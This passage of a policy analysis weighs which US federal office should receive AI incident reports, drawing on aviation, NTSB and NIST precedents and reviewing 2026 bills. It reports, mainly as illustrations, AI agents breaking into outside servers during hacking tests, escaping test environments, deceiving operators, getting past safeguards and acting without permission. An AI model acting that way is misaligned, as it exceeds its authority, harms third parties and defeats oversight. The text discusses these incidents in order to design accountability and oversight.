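If all three hold, the office receives a few reports that flatter the companies sending them, and it can't do much with them. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, writes that one of its agents "briefly accessed" a waterworks supplier's server and that the matter is closed. An analyst asks for the logs and Larkfield declines. The analyst has no other way to get the logs and can't make Larkfield switch off the other copies of the agent.

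All three premises are roughly true of CAISI today. But the conclusion follows only if the office that takes the reports must also hold the missing powers, and other industries have divided those powers among different offices in several ways.

### Aviation: NASA takes the reports and the FAA waives the penalties

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

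The FAA started a reporting program in May 1975, and NASA began running the reporting system in April 1976. The FAA wanted an outsider to run it because it recognized that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from reporting, as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens when a pilot reports, for example, drifting off an assigned altitude. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how to handle it. They may phone the pilot to clarify details. If the report reveals a hazard, they send a warning without names to whoever can fix it. They also return the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, which serves as proof of filing, and eventually destroy the original report.

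The FAA gives the pilot two protections. First, it can't use the pilot's own report to punish them, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime, according to the regulation quoted by NASA (2016). Second, if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, for example from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the license if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within 10 days. This waiver applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

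NASA's system therefore relies on enforcement power, even though NASA has none. Pilots would have much less reason to file reports if they had no penalty to fear.

The system now usually gets over 10,000 reports a month. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway. NASA can't order such changes and acknowledges that it depends on the cooperation of others.

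The reports are a poor guide to how common a hazard is. Pilots filed 69% of those that arrived in February 2026 and mechanics filed 3%, which probably reflects filing habits more than where the dangers are. NASA also warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports. Processing them takes money, too. Some years ago the system's director, Linda Connell, told the news organization InvestigateWest that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. Its staff fully processed only about 20% of the reports at the time.

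### When voluntary reporting fails

People report most readily when a report can't hurt them. Pilots aren't blamed for hitting wildlife, for example, and a study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, although reporting is voluntary.

NASA also runs a confidential system for railroads' close calls, but few railroads joined it. According to the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, the largest railroads resisted because they wanted to keep the ability to discipline workers. The union also cites studies in which Amtrak and some smaller railroads that joined reduced accidents by about 20%. BLET is not neutral, since it represents the workers who would face the discipline, but its explanation fits the pattern of who joined.

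The government has since tried to make joining easier. The Federal Railroad Administration's final rule, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors*, makes permanent the long-standing waivers that exempt participating railroads from certain certification requirements. The agency's list, *Participating Railroads*, includes a pilot program at Norfolk Southern, one of the largest railroads. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would require all the largest railroads and Amtrak to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

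The first premise is too strong as a general rule, but it holds fairly well when an employer decides whether anyone may report. A frontier developer is in the same position as the railroad, because it controls the logs and usually decides what information to share outside the company.

### Transport accidents: evidence without rulemaking

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can't write safety rules, ground an airline or fine a manufacturer for a bad design. But aircraft operators must notify it immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as flight control failures. It can also enter the crash site, take custody of the wreckage and subpoena witnesses and records.

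Aviation has never relied on voluntary reports for its worst events. NASA's confidential system excludes accidents, which are handled through a separate, mandatory channel. Copying only NASA's system for AI would leave out that mandatory channel.

The lack of regulatory power even helps the NTSB. Wei and Heim say that the board's independence from politics and its willingness to involve outside experts make its investigations more collaborative. Companies take part because they want access to the findings. An aircraft manufacturer can send engineers to help investigate a crash of its own plane. This gives the manufacturer some influence, but it also gives the investigators people who know how the plane works, and the board itself decides what caused the crash.

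An NTSB investigation ends with recommendations. The Transportation Department must reply in writing to those addressed to it, normally within 90 days, but it may refuse to carry them out. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the board's chair was still urging Congress in July 2026 to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures. A body that can only recommend has to accept such delays, but the public can at least see who is responsible for them.

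### Building failures: NIST already has subpoenas

NIST is a non-regulatory agency too, but it says its powers to investigate building failures under the 2002 National Construction Safety Team Act are modeled on the NTSB's. The act covers some near-misses, because NIST can send a team after a failure that killed many people or could easily have done so.

The team can enter the site, obtain records, and move and preserve evidence, according to NIST. The U.S. Code's *Briefings, hearings, witnesses, and subpoenas* also allows NIST's director to hold hearings and put witnesses under oath. If someone ignores a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. A team's investigation takes priority over lawsuits and other federal investigations, except when there is a related NTSB investigation or the Attorney General believes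 a crime may have caused the failure.

NIST has used the act for five disasters in more than 20 years: the World Trade Center collapse, the 2003 Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, and the 2021 collapse of an apartment tower in Surfside, Florida. NIST first sent six people to Surfside to preserve evidence and help decide whether a full investigation was needed (Congressional Research Service, 2021). It then opened one and was still working on it more than four years later.

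The results can be worth the wait. After the Joplin tornado, NIST recommended designing important buildings to withstand tornadoes, and engineers later added tornado loads to the national standard for structural design. NIST couldn't order anyone to adopt the new loads. Their legal force came from the states and cities that enforce building codes.

An AI version of the act would address the second premise. After the break-in at the waterworks supplier, a NIST team could obtain Larkfield's logs, question the engineers and demand the network settings from the contractor that built the test. Those settings could matter a great deal, since *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that recent testing failures came from faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. An investigator can't check that claim from outside the company.

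GovAI notes that voluntary investigations, such as the one into the Hugging Face breach, produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

### What protection for reporters costs

Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies often give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting incidents. In one survey Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

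Lawmakers can reduce this fear in four ways:

- Confidentiality. The recipient doesn't reveal who reported, as with NASA and the returned strip.
- Exemption from public-records requests. Journalists and competitors can't obtain the report under the Freedom of Information Act.
- Limits on enforcement. Agencies can't use the report to seek a penalty.
- Limits in court. For example, nobody suing for damages can use the report of a NIST building investigation as evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service.

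Each of these protections can hurt people who usually take no part in negotiations between companies and officials. Suppose Larkfield admits in its report on the waterworks break-in that its engineers had ignored two alerts. If the report is confidential, other customers don't learn that their agents may have the same problem. If it is exempt from records requests, a local newspaper can't use it to find out why the town warned people about their water. If the supplier can't use the report in court, the supplier may have to pay for a cleanup that was Larkfield's fault.

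Secrecy and immunity for companies that report incidents may also weaken deterrence. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies that expected scrutiny took more care. A system that promised complete secrecy and immunity would probably lose much of that benefit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* makes a related objection to a Senate proposal to limit technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. The same objection could be made to the White House task force's November recommendation on liability.

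A sensible compromise is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The supplier couldn't show Larkfield's report to a jury, but it could still demand the alerts, the emails about them and the agent's logs. CIRCIA takes roughly this approach to cyber incidents. The compromise works only if the records survive. NASA can safely destroy its originals because it doesn't deal with accidents, but a recipient of AI reports that did so might destroy the best evidence a victim had. Companies may also respond to the threat of lawsuits by writing less down. GovAI therefore recommends that rules specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

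Reporters can also be protected when reporting is mandatory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, points to the European Union's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, require officials to remove identifying details, and don't punish honest mistakes. The paper suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, researchers who want to reproduce a failure, and courts.

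GovAI's "safe harbor" for early and candid reports fits with this, and its proposal to run pilots first is wise because nobody knows how much protection developers need. A good pilot would make the protection conditional, so that Larkfield would lose it by lying, reporting late or failing to warn the supplier.

### Where the comparisons break down

Confidentiality is a weaker incentive to report in AI than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that a report is easier to trace than a pilot's, which is filed among 10,000 others a month. If a recipient published a warning about an agent that broke into a platform for sharing AI models during a hacking test, every specialist would know which company was involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends sorting reports into categories broad enough to contain a sufficient number each, but with half a dozen developers, such categories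 might be too broad to teach anyone much. Legal limits on how others may use a report therefore matter more.

The small number of reports also has advantages. The 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October are far too few for statistics, but an analyst could read each one closely and phone the company about it, which NASA's staff can't do with the reports they receive.

The biggest difference is that the reporter is a company. A pilot who makes a mistake decides alone whether to send the form, and sends it to protect a license. At Larkfield, an engineer notices the problem, a manager hears about it and a lawyer decides what to disclose. Larkfield also has a rival ready to sign up any customers who leave. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer, partly because of this competition. Another reason is that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions,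 and AI companies have almost no unions.

The FAA's waiver would also be a poor fit for a developer. A careful pilot can easily go five years without a violation, but a company running thousands of agents could use up the waiver on its first violation and then have no reason to report the second until the five years had passed.

In medical devices, where the reporters are also companies, most reports come in because the law requires them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of the FDA's central database. AI developers have some voluntary arrangements with each other, including an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that details of the agreement's use were unclear.

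A recipient can depend less on the companies by also accepting reports from others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A waterworks supplier that finds an intruder in its servers should be able to report it to the same office as Larkfield.

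Somebody has to work out whose agent it was for that call to be useful. Hugging Face still didn't know who had attacked it even though it had found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. GovAI recommends more reliable "agent attribution", meaning ways to trace an agent to the company behind it. With good attribution, the recipient could contact Larkfield before Larkfield decided whether to report.

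### Which job needs which power?

"Enforcement power" covers four powers: to require reports, compel evidence, order action, and punish. Congress could give them to different bodies. The table matches the powers with the five jobs of a recipient.

| Job | Require reports | Compel evidence | Order action | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Needed for incidents that a company would rather hide | Useful when a report has gaps | Not needed | Someone must be able to punish silence |
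| Triage | Not needed | Rarely needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Routing | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Response | Not needed once the report has arrived | Sometimes needed to learn what an agent changed | Needed if a company won't stop the agent | Not needed |
| Learning | Needed for a reasonably complete record | Needed for serious incidents | Not needed if someone must answer recommendations | Harmful in the hands of the analysts |

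To triage and route incident reports, the recipient needs staff and legal permission to share information, but hardly any power over companies. It doesn't need the power to punish and is probably better off without it, since people talk more freely to NASA than they would to the FAA. But if no agency can punish a company for failing to report, required reporting is voluntary in practice.

A government that can require reports must still decide which ones to require. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should begin with the decisions a report is supposed to inform, because these determine the deadline and the contents. Federal agencies have not done this well in cybersecurity. By the government's own count, 22 agencies have reporting requirements, with 13 forms and 10 websites, and only three accept another agency's form.

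Healey's test is helpful for AI too. If officials have to decide tonight whether to warn the waterworks, they need to know which systems the agent entered and whether other copies are running, but not why it happened. If CAISI's evaluators have to decide what to test next, they need the logs and the agent's instructions by next week. If Congress wants to know whether such break-ins are becoming more common, it needs only a few standard facts about each case, as long as every developer supplies them. A single long form due in 72 hours would arrive too late for officials to issue the warning, and developers would have to complete it sooner than the evaluators need it.

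Near-misses are the hardest incidents to cover with a duty to report, because they leave no victim to complain and a company that says nothing is unlikely to get caught. GovAI still wants mandatory regimes to cover them, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The warning signs inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in support that position. Wei and Heim found that most near-miss reporting systems are voluntary, and that researchers agree these systems shouldn't punish people for near-misses they report themselves.

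Deciding what counts as an incident is also hard. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and found no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses in AI. If Larkfield's agents try the same expired password in 400 sessions overnight, the company could reasonably report one near-miss or 400. A workable rule might require one report when an agent gets past an important safeguard, even if it does no harm, and make reporting lesser events voluntary. An independent auditor or investigator with access to the logs could periodically check whether the company had left anything out.

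That access is the most useful power Congress could add. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The EU doesn't require such investigations, although OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. The NTSB and NIST's building teams can compel evidence even though they aren't regulators. The investigator and the office that receives reports could be separate, but they would have to share information.

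Relying on another agency's power to order action is harder. When NASA hears about a dangerous procedure, it can alert the FAA, which can change the procedure or ground the aircraft. A recipient of AI reports could alert the FDA about a medical device or the highway safety agency about a car. But no federal agency has general authority to make a developer stop a dangerous test or withdraw a faulty agent. If Larkfield refused to switch off its agent on a Friday evening, the recipient could warn the supplier and the waterworks within minutes, but someone might have to find a judge to order the shutdown.

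## Which federal recipient do the bills and proposals choose?

Most of the AI safety bills in Congress would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, but their sponsors disagree about which of its offices should handle them. In a June 2026 draft, two House members chose CAISI. A month later they chose a new under secretary instead, and in December another group proposed giving CAISI some regulatory powers. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

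### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the simplest bill on June 25, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) gave developers' deadline as seven days and said Congress would hear of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) confirms both figures and sets a fine of up to $2 million, but each number needs some explanation:

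- Seven days. The clock starts when a developer knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has happened. The Secretary of Commerce must require faster reports of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill doesn't specify how much faster.
- 48 hours. This deadline applies to the Secretary, who must tell Congress within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. The notice goes to four party leaders and six committee chairs. The chairs of the homeland security committees, which oversee CISA, are not among them.
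- $2 million. This is the maximum for one violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A report that arrived ten days late could cost a developer up to $20 million.

The trigger includes a model's attempts to deceive its operators or gain unauthorized access, so the failed login that CIRCIA leaves out would probably count. Developers would also have to report some dangerous capabilities before anyone had used them. A separate clause covers serious near-misses in which only luck prevented harm, for example because a stranger ignored an agent's request for a password.

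Moran made an exception for behavior that an evaluation is designed to provoke, provided that the model isn't in production and the behavior doesn't indicate what it would do in production. OpenAI would seem to have a weak argument for using this exception after the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were taking a hacking test, but the test was not designed to make them attack a real company.

The bill protects the report but not the underlying facts. Nobody could use the report in court against the developer that filed it, and no government could use it to regulate or penalize the developer, except to enforce the reporting rules. Agencies could still use it to deal with the danger, and a victim could sue with evidence from other sources.

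Moran's bill names the Secretary as the recipient but doesn't mention CAISI, so the Secretary could give the work to CAISI or any other part of the department. The Secretary could subpoena records and witnesses only to enforce the reporting rules, and couldn't order a developer to switch off a dangerous model.

### From CAISI to a new under secretary

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, it would have established CAISI by law, under a director appointed by the Secretary. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that incident reports would have gone to CAISI. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that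 the draft would also have given the office $100 million a year, ten times its current allocation. No other proposal has come as close to making CAISI the national recipient for incident reports and funding it accordingly.

By July the sponsors had chosen a different recipient. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write rules and license outside auditors. The sponsors may have moved these jobs out of a standards laboratory because they are a regulator's work.

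A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Members of the public could also file confidential reports, so a company that found someone else's agent in its servers could report it. State attorneys general could ask for copies of the reports and sue developers that broke the rules. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day.

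The July text covers almost the same four kinds of incident as California's law, but theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that leaves its test network would probably qualify, but one that books 30 hotel rooms without permission might not.

The difference between the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline and Moran's seven-day deadline could have mattered in July. If OpenAI had treated the July 5 takeover of its internal service as a reportable event, the FRONTIER Act's deadline would have been July 8, three days before the agents started breaking into Hugging Face. Moran's would have been July 12, a day after the break-in began.

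The new office is a weak point. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates the under secretary in a single line of its definitions and gives that official 180 days to write several sets of regulations and set up the reporting system. Commerce would have to find staff while writing the rules.

The Secretary of Commerce could act on the reports, though. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with the option of renewal. The threshold is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

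Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

### The newest proposals

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would require frontier developers to report incidents, set civil penalties for violations, and create emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In that announcement, the sponsors didn't name the office that would receive the reports, but CAISI is a likely choice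 because the draft gives it many other duties.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. CAISI could require a developer to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

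Evaluators inside the companies would make the government less dependent on reports, since they might see a failed test before company lawyers did. But these evaluators would be less likely to notice what an agent did at a customer's hospital. The new powers could also make engineers more guarded. A developer may readily call CAISI's evaluators now, but would probably hesitate if CAISI could delay the release of its next model.

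Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe a new regulator in Commerce, which would be the natural place to send incident reports, but they don't say how reporting would work or whether CAISI would be involved.

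The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to act to a different department, Homeland Security. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow or stop them, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If Congress passed both of Moran's bills, Commerce would receive the reports and Homeland Security could order the shutdown. His reporting bill allows but doesn't require Commerce to share what it learns for this purpose.

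| Proposal | Status in early December | Who receives reports | CAISI's role | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in June | Secretary of Commerce | Not named | Commerce can enforce the reporting rules; other agencies can respond to the danger |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced in July, since revised | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | None in receiving reports | Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model; federal and state attorneys general can sue |
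| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably CAISI | Sets limits on developers | Secretary of Commerce can block or halt a model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Probably a new Commerce regulator | Unclear | Regulator can refuse to approve a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Mainly a shutdown bill | Unclear; the Commerce Secretary advises | Secretary of Homeland Security can order a shutdown |

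Two narrower bills would strengthen CAISI, but neither would designate a recipient for incident reports. The bill that the House Science Committee (2026) advanced in June would establish CAISI by law inside NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A Commerce Secretary could then no longer abolish it by announcement alone. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

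### One break-in under four designs

Congress could give a recipient's five jobs to CAISI, if it gets new powers, to CISA, to a new regulator in Commerce, or to several agencies through a single portal that sends each one a copy of each report. The table compares these designs.

| Job | CAISI with new powers | CISA | New Commerce regulator | Single portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Needs a night desk | Already takes cyber reports | Needs an office, staff and a form | One form for everyone, if an agency runs it |
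| Triage | Good on models, weak on infrastructure | Good on infrastructure, weak on models | Depends on whom it hires | Each agency judges its own copy |
| Routing | Has contacts with security agencies | Knows infrastructure operators | Must build its contacts | Automatic |
| Response | Can explain the model but needs CISA to help victims | Can help victims but can't judge the model alone | Could have a model suspended | Nobody leads unless the law says who |
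| Learning | Good | Good on attacks, weaker on why a model misbehaved | Potentially good, with audits and subpoenas | Scattered unless one agency keeps every report |

The break-in at the waterworks supplier shows where each design would stall. Suppose it is six on a Friday evening, and Larkfield, the invented company, has stopped the agent that entered the supplier's servers. But 3,000 other customers use the same model, and Larkfield doesn't want to switch it off over the weekend.

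If the report goes to CAISI and someone is on duty to read it, evaluators can start testing the model that night. By Saturday they may know whether the other 3,000 customers are in danger. But CAISI has nobody who helps companies clean up their servers, so it has to hand the supplier's cleanup to CISA, and the waterworks have to wait until CISA starts on it.

If the report goes to CISA, the waterworks probably get their warning first, but CISA's analysts can't tell whether the model will do the same thing elsewhere. They would have to ask Larkfield or CAISI, and Larkfield has a reason to give an optimistic answer. The Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary step in if the system could cause catastrophic harm, but the Secretary would need the same answer. CISA would also struggle with incidents that aren't cyberattacks, such as the one involving the 30 hotel rooms.

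None of the main bills clearly designates CISA as the recipient, although CISA already has a reporting form. Politics may be one reason. Roll Call reported that objections to CISA had helped delay the renewal of a law on sharing cyber threat information.

A new Commerce regulator might not hear about the break-in until Monday evening, when the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours run out. Larkfield would have to tell law enforcement sooner if lives were at imminent risk, but its engineers don't yet know what the agent changed. The under secretary would have to review the report, but the bill's reporting section sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a warning to the supplier. This design does deal best with the 3,000 other copies, because the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model without going to a judge first. A threat to a city's drinking water might meet the bill's threshold, but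 the theft of the supplier's source code probably wouldn't.

A portal would send the report to CISA, CAISI, the Environmental Protection Agency and Commerce within minutes, but none of them would be responsible for phoning the supplier. Congress could fix this by naming a lead agency for each type of incident, which is much easier than hiring a new workforce. But a portal has no staff or powers of its own, so Congress would still need to combine it with at least one of the other three designs.

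### Common objections

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted incident reporting laws for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CIRCIA will add another duty for some incidents. A new federal rule could give companies one more form to file while they are handling an incident. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on incident reporting, which would have limited duplication but also made it harder to correct a weak federal rule. A single form that every recipient accepts would be better. The FRONTIER Act's provision for sending copies of reports to state attorneys general would be a good start if states accepted those copies in place of separate reports.

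Over-reporting is a more serious problem, especially under Moran's bill. Models often try to get around safeguards, and Anthropic has searched 481 million transcripts for misbehavior. If one in 100,000 contained a reportable attempt, Anthropic alone would file about 4,800 reports. The exception for evaluations would remove many of them, but a fine of up to $2 million a day would encourage lawyers to report anything doubtful. The bill directs the Secretary to minimize ambiguity and undue burden, so Commerce could probably let companies group minor attempts together. The FRONTIER Act already separates urgent incidents from the quarterly summaries of internal risk that large developers would file.

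Reports could also leak. A good report describes how an agent got past a safeguard, which could help others do the same, and it may contain trade secrets. Moran's bill exempts reports from public-records requests and requires every agency that receives one to apply the same protections. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials who need to know. But Moran's bill also requires notices to ten members of Congress, and under the FRONTIER Act dozens of state attorneys general could ask for copies. A sensible rule would let many people receive a short notice but restrict the full logs to a very small group.

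The burden on small developers depends on the bill. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they tied its coverage to large AI spending so that smaller companies could avoid "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Its audits apply only to frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. Its incident rule covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which few small companies could afford. A hospital software firm that builds agents on someone else's model would not have to report incidents. This would save the firm some paperwork, but the government might not find out if one of its agents deleted a surgery calendar.

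The Moran bill leaves the thresholds to the Secretary, who could also apply the rules to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. Small companies have more reason to worry about this bill, at least until the Secretary writes the rules.

### Were badly built tests the real problem?

Satya Thallam questions the purpose of the bills, arguing that it makes little difference whether Anthropic's Mythos is as dangerous as the company says. In his view, models escaped this year because their developers had built faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted them. He says years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. If he is right, Congress may not need a new AI regulator to prevent another escape. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly pass an incident reporting law.

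Several cases support him, including Meta's misconfigured test environment and the Anthropic hacking tests that someone had left connected to the internet, both of which can be explained without a new theory of AI.

His explanation is less convincing for the false murder tip in Philadelphia. Anthropic meant that model to work on real web pages, so a closed network would have prevented the tip but also made the test impossible. Very capable agents also look for gaps that a checklist missed, so a test environment that was safe for last year's model may not be safe for this year's.

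Even if Thallam is right about most incidents, his argument supports reporting, because outsiders need the developer's details to check what caused an escape. The choice of recipient also depends on the usual cause, and this year's incidents include both poor security and models misbehaving in properly secured environments. If poor security is the usual cause, CISA is well suited to the work, and its form should ask about passwords, networks and contractors. If models often misbehave despite proper security, the recipient needs CAISI's evaluators.

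### What developers have asked for

The largest developers say they want federal rules, though they have said little about who should receive incident reports. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) described them as "clamoring for regulation". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

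Anthropic has drafted a bill that would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk in one of the bill's categories would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

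This clause is a poor substitute for an incident rule, because its reporting deadline runs from when the evaluator finishes an assessment. If Larkfield's agent broke into the waterworks supplier between assessments, the clause would not require anyone to tell Commerce that weekend.

The draft would also override some state laws. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk that met the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are today. Since the thresholds match, the weakness must lie mostly in other parts of the draft. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its proposals "sensible policies".

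### Why no bill has passed

The main dispute has been over state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. In a September letter (ARI, 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety rules. The December bills leave stronger state laws in place, but may therefore lose the support of people who wanted one national standard. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

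The White House has been another obstacle. In a policy framework earlier in 2026, it told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP. Trump has since taken more interest in overseeing frontier models but has relied on executive orders and voluntary agreements.

Congress also had little time. The Senate was in recess until September 14, while news of further incidents kept arriving (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act that month and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

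The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Hashim and colleagues say Democrats will control, but the bills would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The July FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to set up its reporting system. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if it were enacted in January 2027.
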